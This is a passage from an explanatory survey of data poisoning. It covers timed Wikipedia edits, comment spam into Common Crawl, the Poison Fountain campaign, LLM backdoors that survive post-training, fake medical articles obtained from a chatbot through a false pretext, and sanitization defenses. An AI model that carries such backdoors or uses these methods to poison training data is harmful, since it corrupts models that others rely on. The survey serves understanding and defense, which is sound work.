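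The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list. To test whether this matters, Carlini and colleagues looked for images that an attacker could buy control of and whose captions already suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 of these in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the images, and trained a model on it to match images with text. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter classify a harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

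They found no sign that anyone had used this attack. They searched LAION-400M and a smaller collection for domains that had changed both owner and images since the list came out, and the only match belonged to a speculator serving adverts.

Dataset publishers can fix this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image with its address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code, so a developer can discard images that no longer match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

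Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Sites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would.

### Editing just before the snapshot

Wikipedia publishes its text as complete snapshots, so a developer doesn't have to visit each page. Anyone can edit an article, but editors often undo vandalism within minutes, and an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could choose the time. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so it reached a given article at about the same point in every run:

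$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start time of the current snapshot, which Wikipedia announced publicly, and $t_i$ is when the program copies article $i$. The other two are the corresponding times for the previous snapshot. If the program copied an article five hours into the previous snapshot, the attacker edits it just under five hours into the current one. The snapshot keeps the change permanently, even if an editor undoes it an hour later.

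The predictions were usually accurate to within about half an hour. The researchers combined them with records of how quickly editors had undone past changes, and estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that blocks and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker who cares about only a few articles could keep trying on each of them.

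One suggested defense is to copy Wikipedia articles in random order. Another is to hold each snapshot back for a while so that trusted editors can correct it. On English Wikipedia, editors made about 50% of their reversions within five minutes of the edit and 90% within a day.

Wikipedia has since moved from two snapshots a month to one, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket in its public task tracker. This halves an attacker's opportunities, though security was apparently not the reason for the change. The ticket doesn't mention poisoning, and it recommends files from a new system because that system is more stable. The Foundation builds the new files from a table of current page versions that updates daily, so a bad edit that is live at the last update before an export could presumably still get in.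 The old system also still produces one widely used file of current articles.

### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection for training language models. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of a large part of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how an attacker could get text into the Common Crawl portion by running a program that posts comments on ordinary web pages.

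A comment reaches the training set only if it gets through several stages, and the researchers' HalfLife method multiplies the probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text captured}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in their saved copies with poisoned ones, which averaged 37.5 words. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. They then applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a test for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters.

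The result is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. An earlier study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. To get 250 comments into the training set, an attacker would have to try

$$\frac{250}{0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 186{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

Most of these attempts would end as soon as the program found no comments on the page. The attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which a program could do easily.

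The true number of pages is probably higher. The 3.4% counts pages that display comments, and many of those don't let a stranger post. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If the attacker can use only pages that don't require an account, the number of pages rises to about 820,000. Spam protection would raise it further. The 250 documents in the earlier study also averaged 1,680 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. No one has shown that 250 texts of that length are enough.

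However, the calculation assumes that the attacker picks pages without considering whether they will pass the filters. The filters apply to whole pages, so a short comment makes little difference: 7.2% of pages passed with their original comments and 5.5% with the poisoned ones. When Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly reword the comments to get past the filters, survival didn't improve significantly. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages in good English that are likely to pass anyway. Developers of open datasets publish their filters, so the attacker can test pages in advance.

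Developers could remove comments before training, or filter them separately from the main text. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added comments as suspicious.

### Adverts and rewritten text

An outsider can pay an advertising network to place content on thousands of sites, but text placed this way is unlikely to reach Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. A site normally sends an empty slot, which code in the visitor's browser fills later, and Common Crawl saves the page without running that code.

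They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page, which the browser shields from the page around it. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was either automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray code.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this step on several kinds of poison, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while gibberish meant to make a model produce nonsense survived in 1.2%. In documents meant to make a model answer harmful requests after a trigger, 70% of the harmful answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors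 that depend on an odd string, but a weak one against plausible false claims.

### Do the comments change a model?

Getting text into a training set helps an attacker only if the model learns from it. Graf and colleagues tested this with a design from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which the poison promotes one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of five sizes on web text with poison mixed in. They then gave each model new questions and compared the probability of an answer favouring the promoted company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would prefer each company about half the time, and models trained without poison preferred the promoted company 51–57% of the time.

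They repeated the test after instruction tuning, a second round of training on poison-free sample requests and good answers. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the preference, averaged over three pairs of rivals. The percentages in the headings are the poison's share of the tokens in the first round of training.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
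|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the bias was clear at every model size. Tuning removed most of it, especially in the larger models. With only 20 test questions per pair of rivals, the remaining two or three points could be chance. The main results used poison laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Poison without the user and assistant labels worked about as well before tuning, but its effect disappeared after tuning in the two largest models.

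These models were also trained on far more poison than 250 comments. The largest one trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poison rate amounts to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. By the HalfLife estimate, inserting that many into a training set would take attempts on nearly 8 million pages. Posting comments therefore looks like a feasible way to plant a few hundred short texts, but the experiments don't show that a few hundred would bias a finished chatbot.

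### Poison Fountain

Website owners don't need to post altered data elsewhere, because they control their own pages. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks them to use that control against AI developers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the campaign's website calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the campaign work for major US AI companies.

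Poison Fountain supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages. A crawler that follows them receives a practically endless supply of faulty text, including code with logic errors and other bugs. Other programmers have built tools around the project. *miasma*, which traps crawlers in a maze of links, uses Poison Fountain as its default source of text. *Discourse Poison Fountain* adds the hidden links to discussion forums. By default, it includes an instruction for crawlers to avoid the poisoned pages, so only crawlers that ignore the instruction will collect them.

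The number of sites taking part in Poison Fountain is unknown, as is the amount of its material that gets past developers' filters. No one has yet shown that it made any model worse. The 250-document result does little to help estimate its effect, because that result concerns a backdoor with a trigger and Poison Fountain is an indiscriminate attack. The image experiments suggest that broad damage takes a much larger share of the data, particularly if no one has optimised the poison against the model.

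### False pages that a chatbot looks up

Some news reports use "poisoning" for a different kind of attack. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, add the pages they find to their input and base the answer on them. A false page can then produce a false answer without changing the model's parameters. In the older taxonomy this is an exploratory attack, because it does not affect training.

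In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Germain describes publishing an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. A day is far too short for several companies to train and release new models, although Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, presented the stunt as an attack on training. The answers also seemed to change when Germain edited the page, as one would expect if the chatbots were reading the live version.

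AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) also mistakes false search results for poisoned training data. After members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, DuckDuckGo's search summary repeated the claim for a time. The summary was almost certainly drawing on search results, since the posts gave a date of death in June 2026 and the summary was correct again by the time of the article in August.

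Asking the same question with web search turned off can help tell the two apart. If the model still gives the false answer, it may have learned it in training, in which case deleting the page won't help. The same page can do both kinds of harm, because a crawler may collect it for the next training set while chatbots are still quoting it.

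## What does poisoning do to large language models?

Poisoned text in a large language model's training data can plant a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, or it can make the model worse in general. The two kinds of damage seem to depend on different quantities. In experiments so far, whether a trigger worked has depended on the number of poisoned documents, almost regardless of the amount of clean text. Researchers have instead measured the general loss of quality against the poison's share of the data.

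Training sets keep growing, so an attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the data needs more documents every year. If the attack takes a fixed number of documents instead, the same few hundred are still enough.

### A few hundred documents

The study behind the figure of 250 documents is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues set out to separate number from share. The main earlier study had trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same amount of poison. Souly and colleagues instead gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. Larger models therefore saw far more clean text:

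| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion |

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wants the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data and trained three models for each configuration, 72 in total.

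They measured success by perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the token $t_i$ the probability $p(t_i)$ after reading everything before it, the perplexity of a text with $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered an increase of 50 a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were too few.

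The models coherently continued the control prompts, which lacked the trigger. As a second control, the researchers varied the amount of clean data while keeping the model the same, training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual number of tokens. The same number of poisoned documents again had a similar effect.

They also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies saved about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through and near the end. All the copies learned the switch after about four batches of 1,024 poisoned samples. That is far more than 250 samples, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because the models learned less from each sample when poison was packed densely into a batch.

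The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. They fitted this formula to the success rate with $\beta$ poisoned samples in a dataset of $n$:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers mean little. But in any formula that fits, the number of poisoned samples has to stay almost constant as the dataset size $n$ grows.

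### Why the number might stay the same

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes suggests an explanation. It gave a very high spam score to words that were new to the filter, and would have done so even in an inbox of ten million emails, because no clean email contained those words. Clean text likewise has no examples of what should follow a trigger string, so no amount of it contradicts the poison.

Clean training could still erase the backdoor by accident, because it keeps changing the parameters that store it. It did so in the Pythia experiments, but slowly. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on only one poisoned document per billion tokens, so it must have either forgotten the backdoor more slowly than the smallest model or learned more from each document. Souly and colleagues favour the second explanation, since larger models generally need fewer examples to learn, but they didn't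 test either one directly.

The result doesn't refute the lethal dose conjecture, under which the number of poisoned samples a learner can tolerate grows with the size of its dataset. That conjecture is about the best possible defence, whereas these models had no defence.

The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant over a twentyfold range of clean data, but it may not stay constant for commercial models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours, and the researchers leave open whether a more complex one, such as taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would require more poisoned documents. Developers also train a model further before releasing it as a chatbot, so the researchers did not demonstrate a complete attack on one.

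### What survives later training

Developers first train a language model on web text, which is called pretraining. They then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which uses much smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested which poisoned behaviours survive post-training. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained the models, first with instruction tuning on helpful and safe answers, then on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely.

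The poison consisted of imitation chats in the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format the finished models used. The researchers tested four behaviours:

| Poisoned behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Persisted, and leaked more than a hand-written attack in models above 1 billion parameters |
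| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Persisted as a bias towards the attacker's answer |

For gibberish, they also trained models with less poison. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or a million tokens. They tested the other three behaviours only at 0.1%, which is 100 million tokens, so the 250-document result may not apply to those.

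Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data they used, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of its articles just before a snapshot, which comes to almost 0.3% of the data. But to reach that figure, the attacker would have to replace the whole text of each edited article, and editors would surely notice.

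The third attack failed, but it might work on more capable models. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal or a harmful answer, so post-training hadn't removed every trace of the poison. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training, but they had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining.

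Post-training that happens to oppose the poisoned behaviour can greatly weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a GPT-3.5-turbo model with the German backdoor and fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose such examples on purpose, and ordinary chat data may contain nothing like them.

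The evidence on whether false beliefs persist is mixed. The bias persisted in Zhang and colleagues' models, but Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of a similar bias from theirs. In Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the effects of pretraining poison persisted after clean post-training turned the models into agents, and capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal them.

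### False medical claims

Misinformation about a single subject falls between a triggered behaviour and a general loss of quality. It needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get a false answer, but it doesn't affect most other answers. This makes it similar to a subpopulation attack.

Alber and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write fake medical articles that contradicted accepted practice but read like real research. The model was supposed to refuse, but complied when told that the articles would help combat misinformation. According to the paper's supplement, 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens cost less than $100 to generate.

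The researchers then replaced some of The Pile, a large public text collection, with the fake articles and trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on it. In the first experiments, on general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, the poison made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. Later experiments targeted only vaccines and used much less poison. A passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

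To measure harm, the researchers had the models complete short openings and judged hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The study's supplement lists plain openings such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine, so a user wouldn't have to do anything unusual to get a harmful answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, nevertheless calls these prompts adversarial. However, the models had not been post-trained as chatbots, so the study doesn't show that the misinformation would survive post-training.

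The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including several medical exams. One of these exams, MedQA, has 1,273 test questions. If only a few of them are about vaccines, a model could get all of those wrong without a noticeable drop in its score.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers than checking the models' exam scores. They extracted the medical claims from each answer and compared them with a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. The review reports that this method caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

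It is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more in an attack of this kind. Unlike a trigger string, vaccines are mentioned in much clean text, which the poison has to outweigh. Success may depend on the poison's share of the text about vaccines, much as Nightshade's pictures of dogs compete mainly with other pictures of dogs.

### How general quality declines

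Campaigns such as Poison Fountain aim to make models worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how this kind of damage grows with the amount of poison. The researchers trained models with between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters on poisoned web text. In one version, the poison was chats in which a message with a trigger gets a reply of random characters, almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack. In another, the reply was in French. A small dose of such documents can plant a backdoor, but the researchers used larger doses and ignored the trigger. They measured perplexity on clean text and compared each model with an unpoisoned one of the same design trained for just as long.

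If $\epsilon$ is the poison's share of the training tokens, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

If perplexity rises from 20 to 21, $\Delta$ is 0.05. The exponent $a$ describes how quickly the damage grows as poison is added. Ten times as much poison does ten times the damage when $a = 1$ and a hundred times when $a = 2$.

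The fitted exponent was fractional and changed during training. In the smaller models, it was near 1 early on, then fell towards 0, so the damage came to depend less on the amount of poison. In the larger models, it also started near 1 but rose above it. At the end of the planned training, both $a$ and $C$ were higher in larger models. A higher $C$ means more damage at high poison rates, but a higher $a$ means the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls, so these results don't imply that larger models are more vulnerable at every dose. The largest model is also a poor comparison, since it trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice what the researchers' budget formula gives for its size.

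### Why a whole number would be expected

The exponents are surprising because a simple argument predicts $a = 2$. Suppose the training loss is a mixture of the loss on clean text, $L_c$, and the loss on poison, $L_p$:

$$L_\epsilon(w) = (1-\epsilon)\,L_c(w) + \epsilon\,L_p(w)$$

Let $w_0$ be the parameters that minimise $L_c$, where the clean loss has zero slope. The poison adds a slope of $\epsilon g$ there, with $g = \nabla L_p(w_0)$. If $H$ is the Hessian of $L_c$ at that point, the minimum moves by about $-\epsilon H^{-1} g$, a distance proportional to $\epsilon$. Because the clean loss is flat at $w_0$, its first change comes from the curvature:

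$$L_c(w_\epsilon) - L_c(w_0) \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so for small changes $\Delta$ is about equal to this difference and also grows with $\epsilon^2$. The mean behaves the same way, since twice as many false values shift it about twice as far, which quadruples the extra squared error on genuine data. Halder and colleagues prove more generally that if the losses are smooth enough and clean training has reached a proper minimum, the exponent must be a whole number, normally 2.

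Their explanation for the fractional exponents is that a language model stops training long before it reaches a minimum. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, training for a time $T$ covers a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$ of the distance to the minimum. Steep directions are soon finished, while directions with $\lambda$ far below $1/T$ have hardly begun. Halder and colleagues assume that a model has a great many nearly flat directions and that their number follows a power law, so that longer training always reaches new ones. Two things then happen as training continues. The part of the clean text that the model hasn't yet learned shrinks as $T^{-\beta}$, and the displacement caused by poison grows as $T^{\gamma}$. At the training time where the two effects balance, the exponent is

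$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta + \gamma}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, $a$ is about 1.33.

They support the assumption by measuring the curvature of one model with 168 million parameters, and they also solve a much simpler regression problem exactly. In that problem, the exponent depends on the number of samples per parameter. For one setting of the data, it is 1 with many samples per parameter and 0.5 with only a few, because a single poisoned sample can then overwhelm the clean ones. They describe the connection to real language models as a hypothesis.

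The formula may not apply to the fitted curves. Because the balancing time depends on $\epsilon$, the formula compares models that train for longer when they have less poison, whereas the fitted curves compare models after about the same amount of training. At a fixed training time, the theory predicts damage of the form $A\epsilon + B\epsilon^2$. On a logarithmic plot, the slope of this curve rises gradually from 1 to 2, so over a limited range it can look like a power law with an exponent of 1.3 or 1.6. The linear term may arise simply because, if 1% of a fixed training budget goes to poison, the model trains on 1% less clean text. None of this explains the exponents below 1 in the smaller models, which remain more puzzling.

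The evidence that the share of poison matters for general quality is also less direct than the evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters for triggers. Halder and colleagues varied the share but didn't hold the number of poisoned documents constant while adding clean text. The theory does give a reason to expect share to matter, because clean text and poison influence the same parameters, and $\epsilon$ determines how much weight each gets. If so, 250 documents of bad text would have practically no effect on a large model's general quality, and a campaign that produced a fixed amount of bad text would matter less as training sets grew.

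### What benchmark scores can reveal

Good benchmark scores are reasonable evidence that a model hasn't suffered heavy, widespread damage. Mild damage is harder to rule out. Halder and colleagues could measure small increases in perplexity only because they had trained a matching clean model for each poisoned one. Users have no matching clean model, and two commercial models differ in so many other ways that users can't tell from a gap of a point or two whether either was poisoned.

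Benchmark scores are almost useless for detecting backdoors, because benchmark questions don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard benchmarks on a Pythia model with the German backdoor, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. In their Llama experiments, the backdoored model even scored higher than the control. After fine-tuning on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, it answered 75% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, compared with 50% for a model fine-tuned on the same number of clean samples. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 95%. The researchers suspect that the poisoned dataset lowered the score less because it was more varied.

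A false belief is easier to find than a backdoor because it affects everyone who asks about the subject. One of Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models answered that Texas is smaller than California, and a single question was enough to reveal the error. A hospital that wants to use a model for advice on vaccines could therefore learn more by asking it a few hundred questions about vaccines and having a doctor check the answers than by giving it a general medical exam.

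## Can a defender find and remove the poisoned samples?

Removing suspicious samples before or during training is called sanitization. The case for it is that a poisoned sample just like the clean data would barely change the model, so an attacker has to make the poison different in some way, and a defender can look for the difference. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters, which differ in what they measure:

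| Filter | Measure of how suspicious a sample is |
|---|---|
| Distance | Distance from the centre of its class |
| Slab | Distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres |
| Neighbour | Distance to its fifth-nearest sample |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data |
| Subspace | The part of the sample that lies outside the data's main directions of variation |

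RONI, one of the SpamBayes defences, instead measured an email's effect on the predictions for held-out mail.

The distance filter is the simplest of the five. The defender

1. averages the inputs of each class $y$ to find its centre $\mu_y$;
2. computes each sample's distance from the centre of the class on its label, $s(x, y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$;
3. removes the samples with the largest distances, for instance 5% of each class;
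4. trains on the rest.

In the earlier example, three false values of 1,000 were added to a hundred measurements around 10. The centre is the poisoned mean, 38.8. The genuine values lie about 29 from it and the false ones about 961, so discarding the five furthest values removes all three false ones and two genuine ones.

### A limit on the damage past a filter

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated how much damage any attack could do past a combined distance and slab filter. Let $F$ be the set of samples that pass the filter. As in the earlier bound based on room, the trained model's total loss can't exceed that of any other model $w$, whose loss on each poison is at most its loss on the worst sample in $F$. With $\epsilon$ poisons per clean sample, the average loss on clean data after any attack is therefore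 at most about

$$\min_{w} \Big[ L_c(w) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(w; x, y) \Big]$$

where $L_c(w)$ is the average loss of $w$ on the clean data. Every $w$ gives a valid limit, and the researchers search for the lowest. They alternate between finding the permitted sample that the current $w$ fits worst and adjusting $w$ to fit it better. The samples found along the way also form an attack, which shows how close the limit is to real damage.

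The limit is approximate. It assumes that the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean samples that matter.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which a real defender wouldn't know. With 30 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, they certified an error rate of at most 7% for the digits 1 and 7 and at most 10% for the dog and fish photographs. The worst attack they ran produced an error rate of 4%.

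The same filter was much less effective on text. For a classifier that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has plenty of ways to write a harmful review that stays within the filter's limits. For IMDB and the Enron emails, the calculated bounds on the damage were far above what the attacks achieved. The bounds may overstate the danger because they allow fractional word counts, which no real text has, but they can't be used to certify that the text classifiers are safe.

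Computing the bound requires clean data, so developers can use it to compare filters on a trusted dataset but not to guarantee a model trained on untrusted data.

### How poison misleads the filter itself

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. Suppose each class has 50 clean samples and an attacker adds 30 samples to one class, all at the same point. They make up 37.5% of that class, so its centre moves 37.5% of the way towards that point. Three such samples would move it less than 6% of the way.

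Steinhardt and colleagues found that a filter can be much weaker when it estimates the class centres from poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, they could still certify both image datasets. With 30%, their attack raised the error rate to 22% on dogs and fish and to 40% on the digits, where the limit for a filter that knows the true centres is 7%. The slab filter measures distance along the line between the two class centres. The poison pulls one centre sideways, which rotates that line and lets through samples that the original filter would have rejected.

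Other filters have a similar weakness. The loss filter relies on a model trained on the poisoned data, and if that model fits the poison well, the samples with high loss may be genuine.

One solution is to fit the filter to data the attacker can't alter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes the defender starts with such a dataset, and that the attacker knows the resulting filter but can't change it. For some thresholds and data, no amount of poison can then produce the model the attacker wants, but for others the attacker can still get arbitrarily close to it.

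### Poison designed to pass

Koh and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can beat all five filters by adding only 3 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones. The defender removed 5% of each class, which would have been enough to remove all the poison if the filters had ranked it as the most suspicious.

The attack clusters its poisoned samples because small groups of similar samples can strongly affect the results of the neighbour, subspace and loss filters. A poisoned email with several near-copies has close neighbours, even if the group is far from all the other emails. A cluster is also more likely than a single sample to become one of the main directions that the subspace filter accepts as normal. Fitting a cluster reduces the total training loss more than fitting a single odd sample, so training tends to lower the poison's loss.

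An attacker can cluster poisoned samples without making them less effective. For two-class SVMs and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues prove that if scattered poison can produce a given model, the same amount placed at two points, one per class, can produce it too. The theorem assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and that the permitted region for each class has no dents or holes. A defender could delete repeated samples, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

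Clustering the poison doesn't get it past the distance and slab filters, because 3% poison hardly moves the class centres. To get past these filters, the attacker searches for the most harmful samples within their limits. Two of the three attacks also start from an inaccurate target model, as the model-targeted attacks do, and use only poison that this model fits well. If the attack works, the victim's model ends up close to the target, so the poison passes the loss filter.

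Against the most effective filter, the best attack on Enron raised a linear SVM's error rate from 3% to 24%, using about 124 poisoned emails alongside 4,137 clean ones. On IMDB, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. Suya and colleagues measured an increase of 31.9 percentage points on Enron with the same budget and no filter, so the best filter seems to have prevented about a third of the damage. The attack on the digits 1 and 7 had almost no effect, as the earlier bounds would suggest.

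The loss filter is more useful than these results suggest. In the main tests, the attacker knew the training procedure, the clean training data and even the test set. Without a target model, the same type of attack reached only 10% on Enron. The loss filter also reduced the damage considerably when the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or made only one pass over the data.

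### Looking for a shared direction

Poison has to pull the model somewhere, and clustered poison pulls it in much the same direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, use this to find it. The defender

1. trains a model on all the data;
2. computes the gradient of the loss on each sample and subtracts the average gradient;
3. finds the direction $v$ along which these centred gradients vary most;
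4. gives each sample the score $\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar{g}) \cdot v\big)^2$, where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\bar{g}$ the average;
5. removes the samples with the highest scores and repeats from step 1.

A single odd sample may have a large gradient, but a group of samples whose gradients point the same way increases the variance of the whole set in that direction. If the clean gradients don't vary too widely in any direction, the remaining error in the average gradient is on the order of the square root of the poisoned share and doesn't grow with the number of features.

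Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their defence, Sever, on Enron with poison made by Koh and colleagues' method. With 1% poison, the worst of many attacks raised the error rate to 7.3%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for the other defences. With 3% poison, it reached 13.5%, because the model had classified some of the poison correctly. Those samples had a gradient of zero, so the defender could detect them only after removing the rest. A third round of removal lowered the error rate to 7.4% or less. That is still more than twice the clean rate, and the attack method wasn't designed to evade Sever.

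In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied the same scoring to a neural network's internal representation of each image, one class at a time. Their attacker stamped a small mark on 250 images and labelled them as another class, and the trained network then misclassified about 90% of marked test images. Distance from the class centre separated the marked images poorly, and scores computed directly from the pixels didn't work either. But the mark was a strong signal in the network's internal representation, and removing the highest-scoring images and retraining eliminated most or all of the backdoor.

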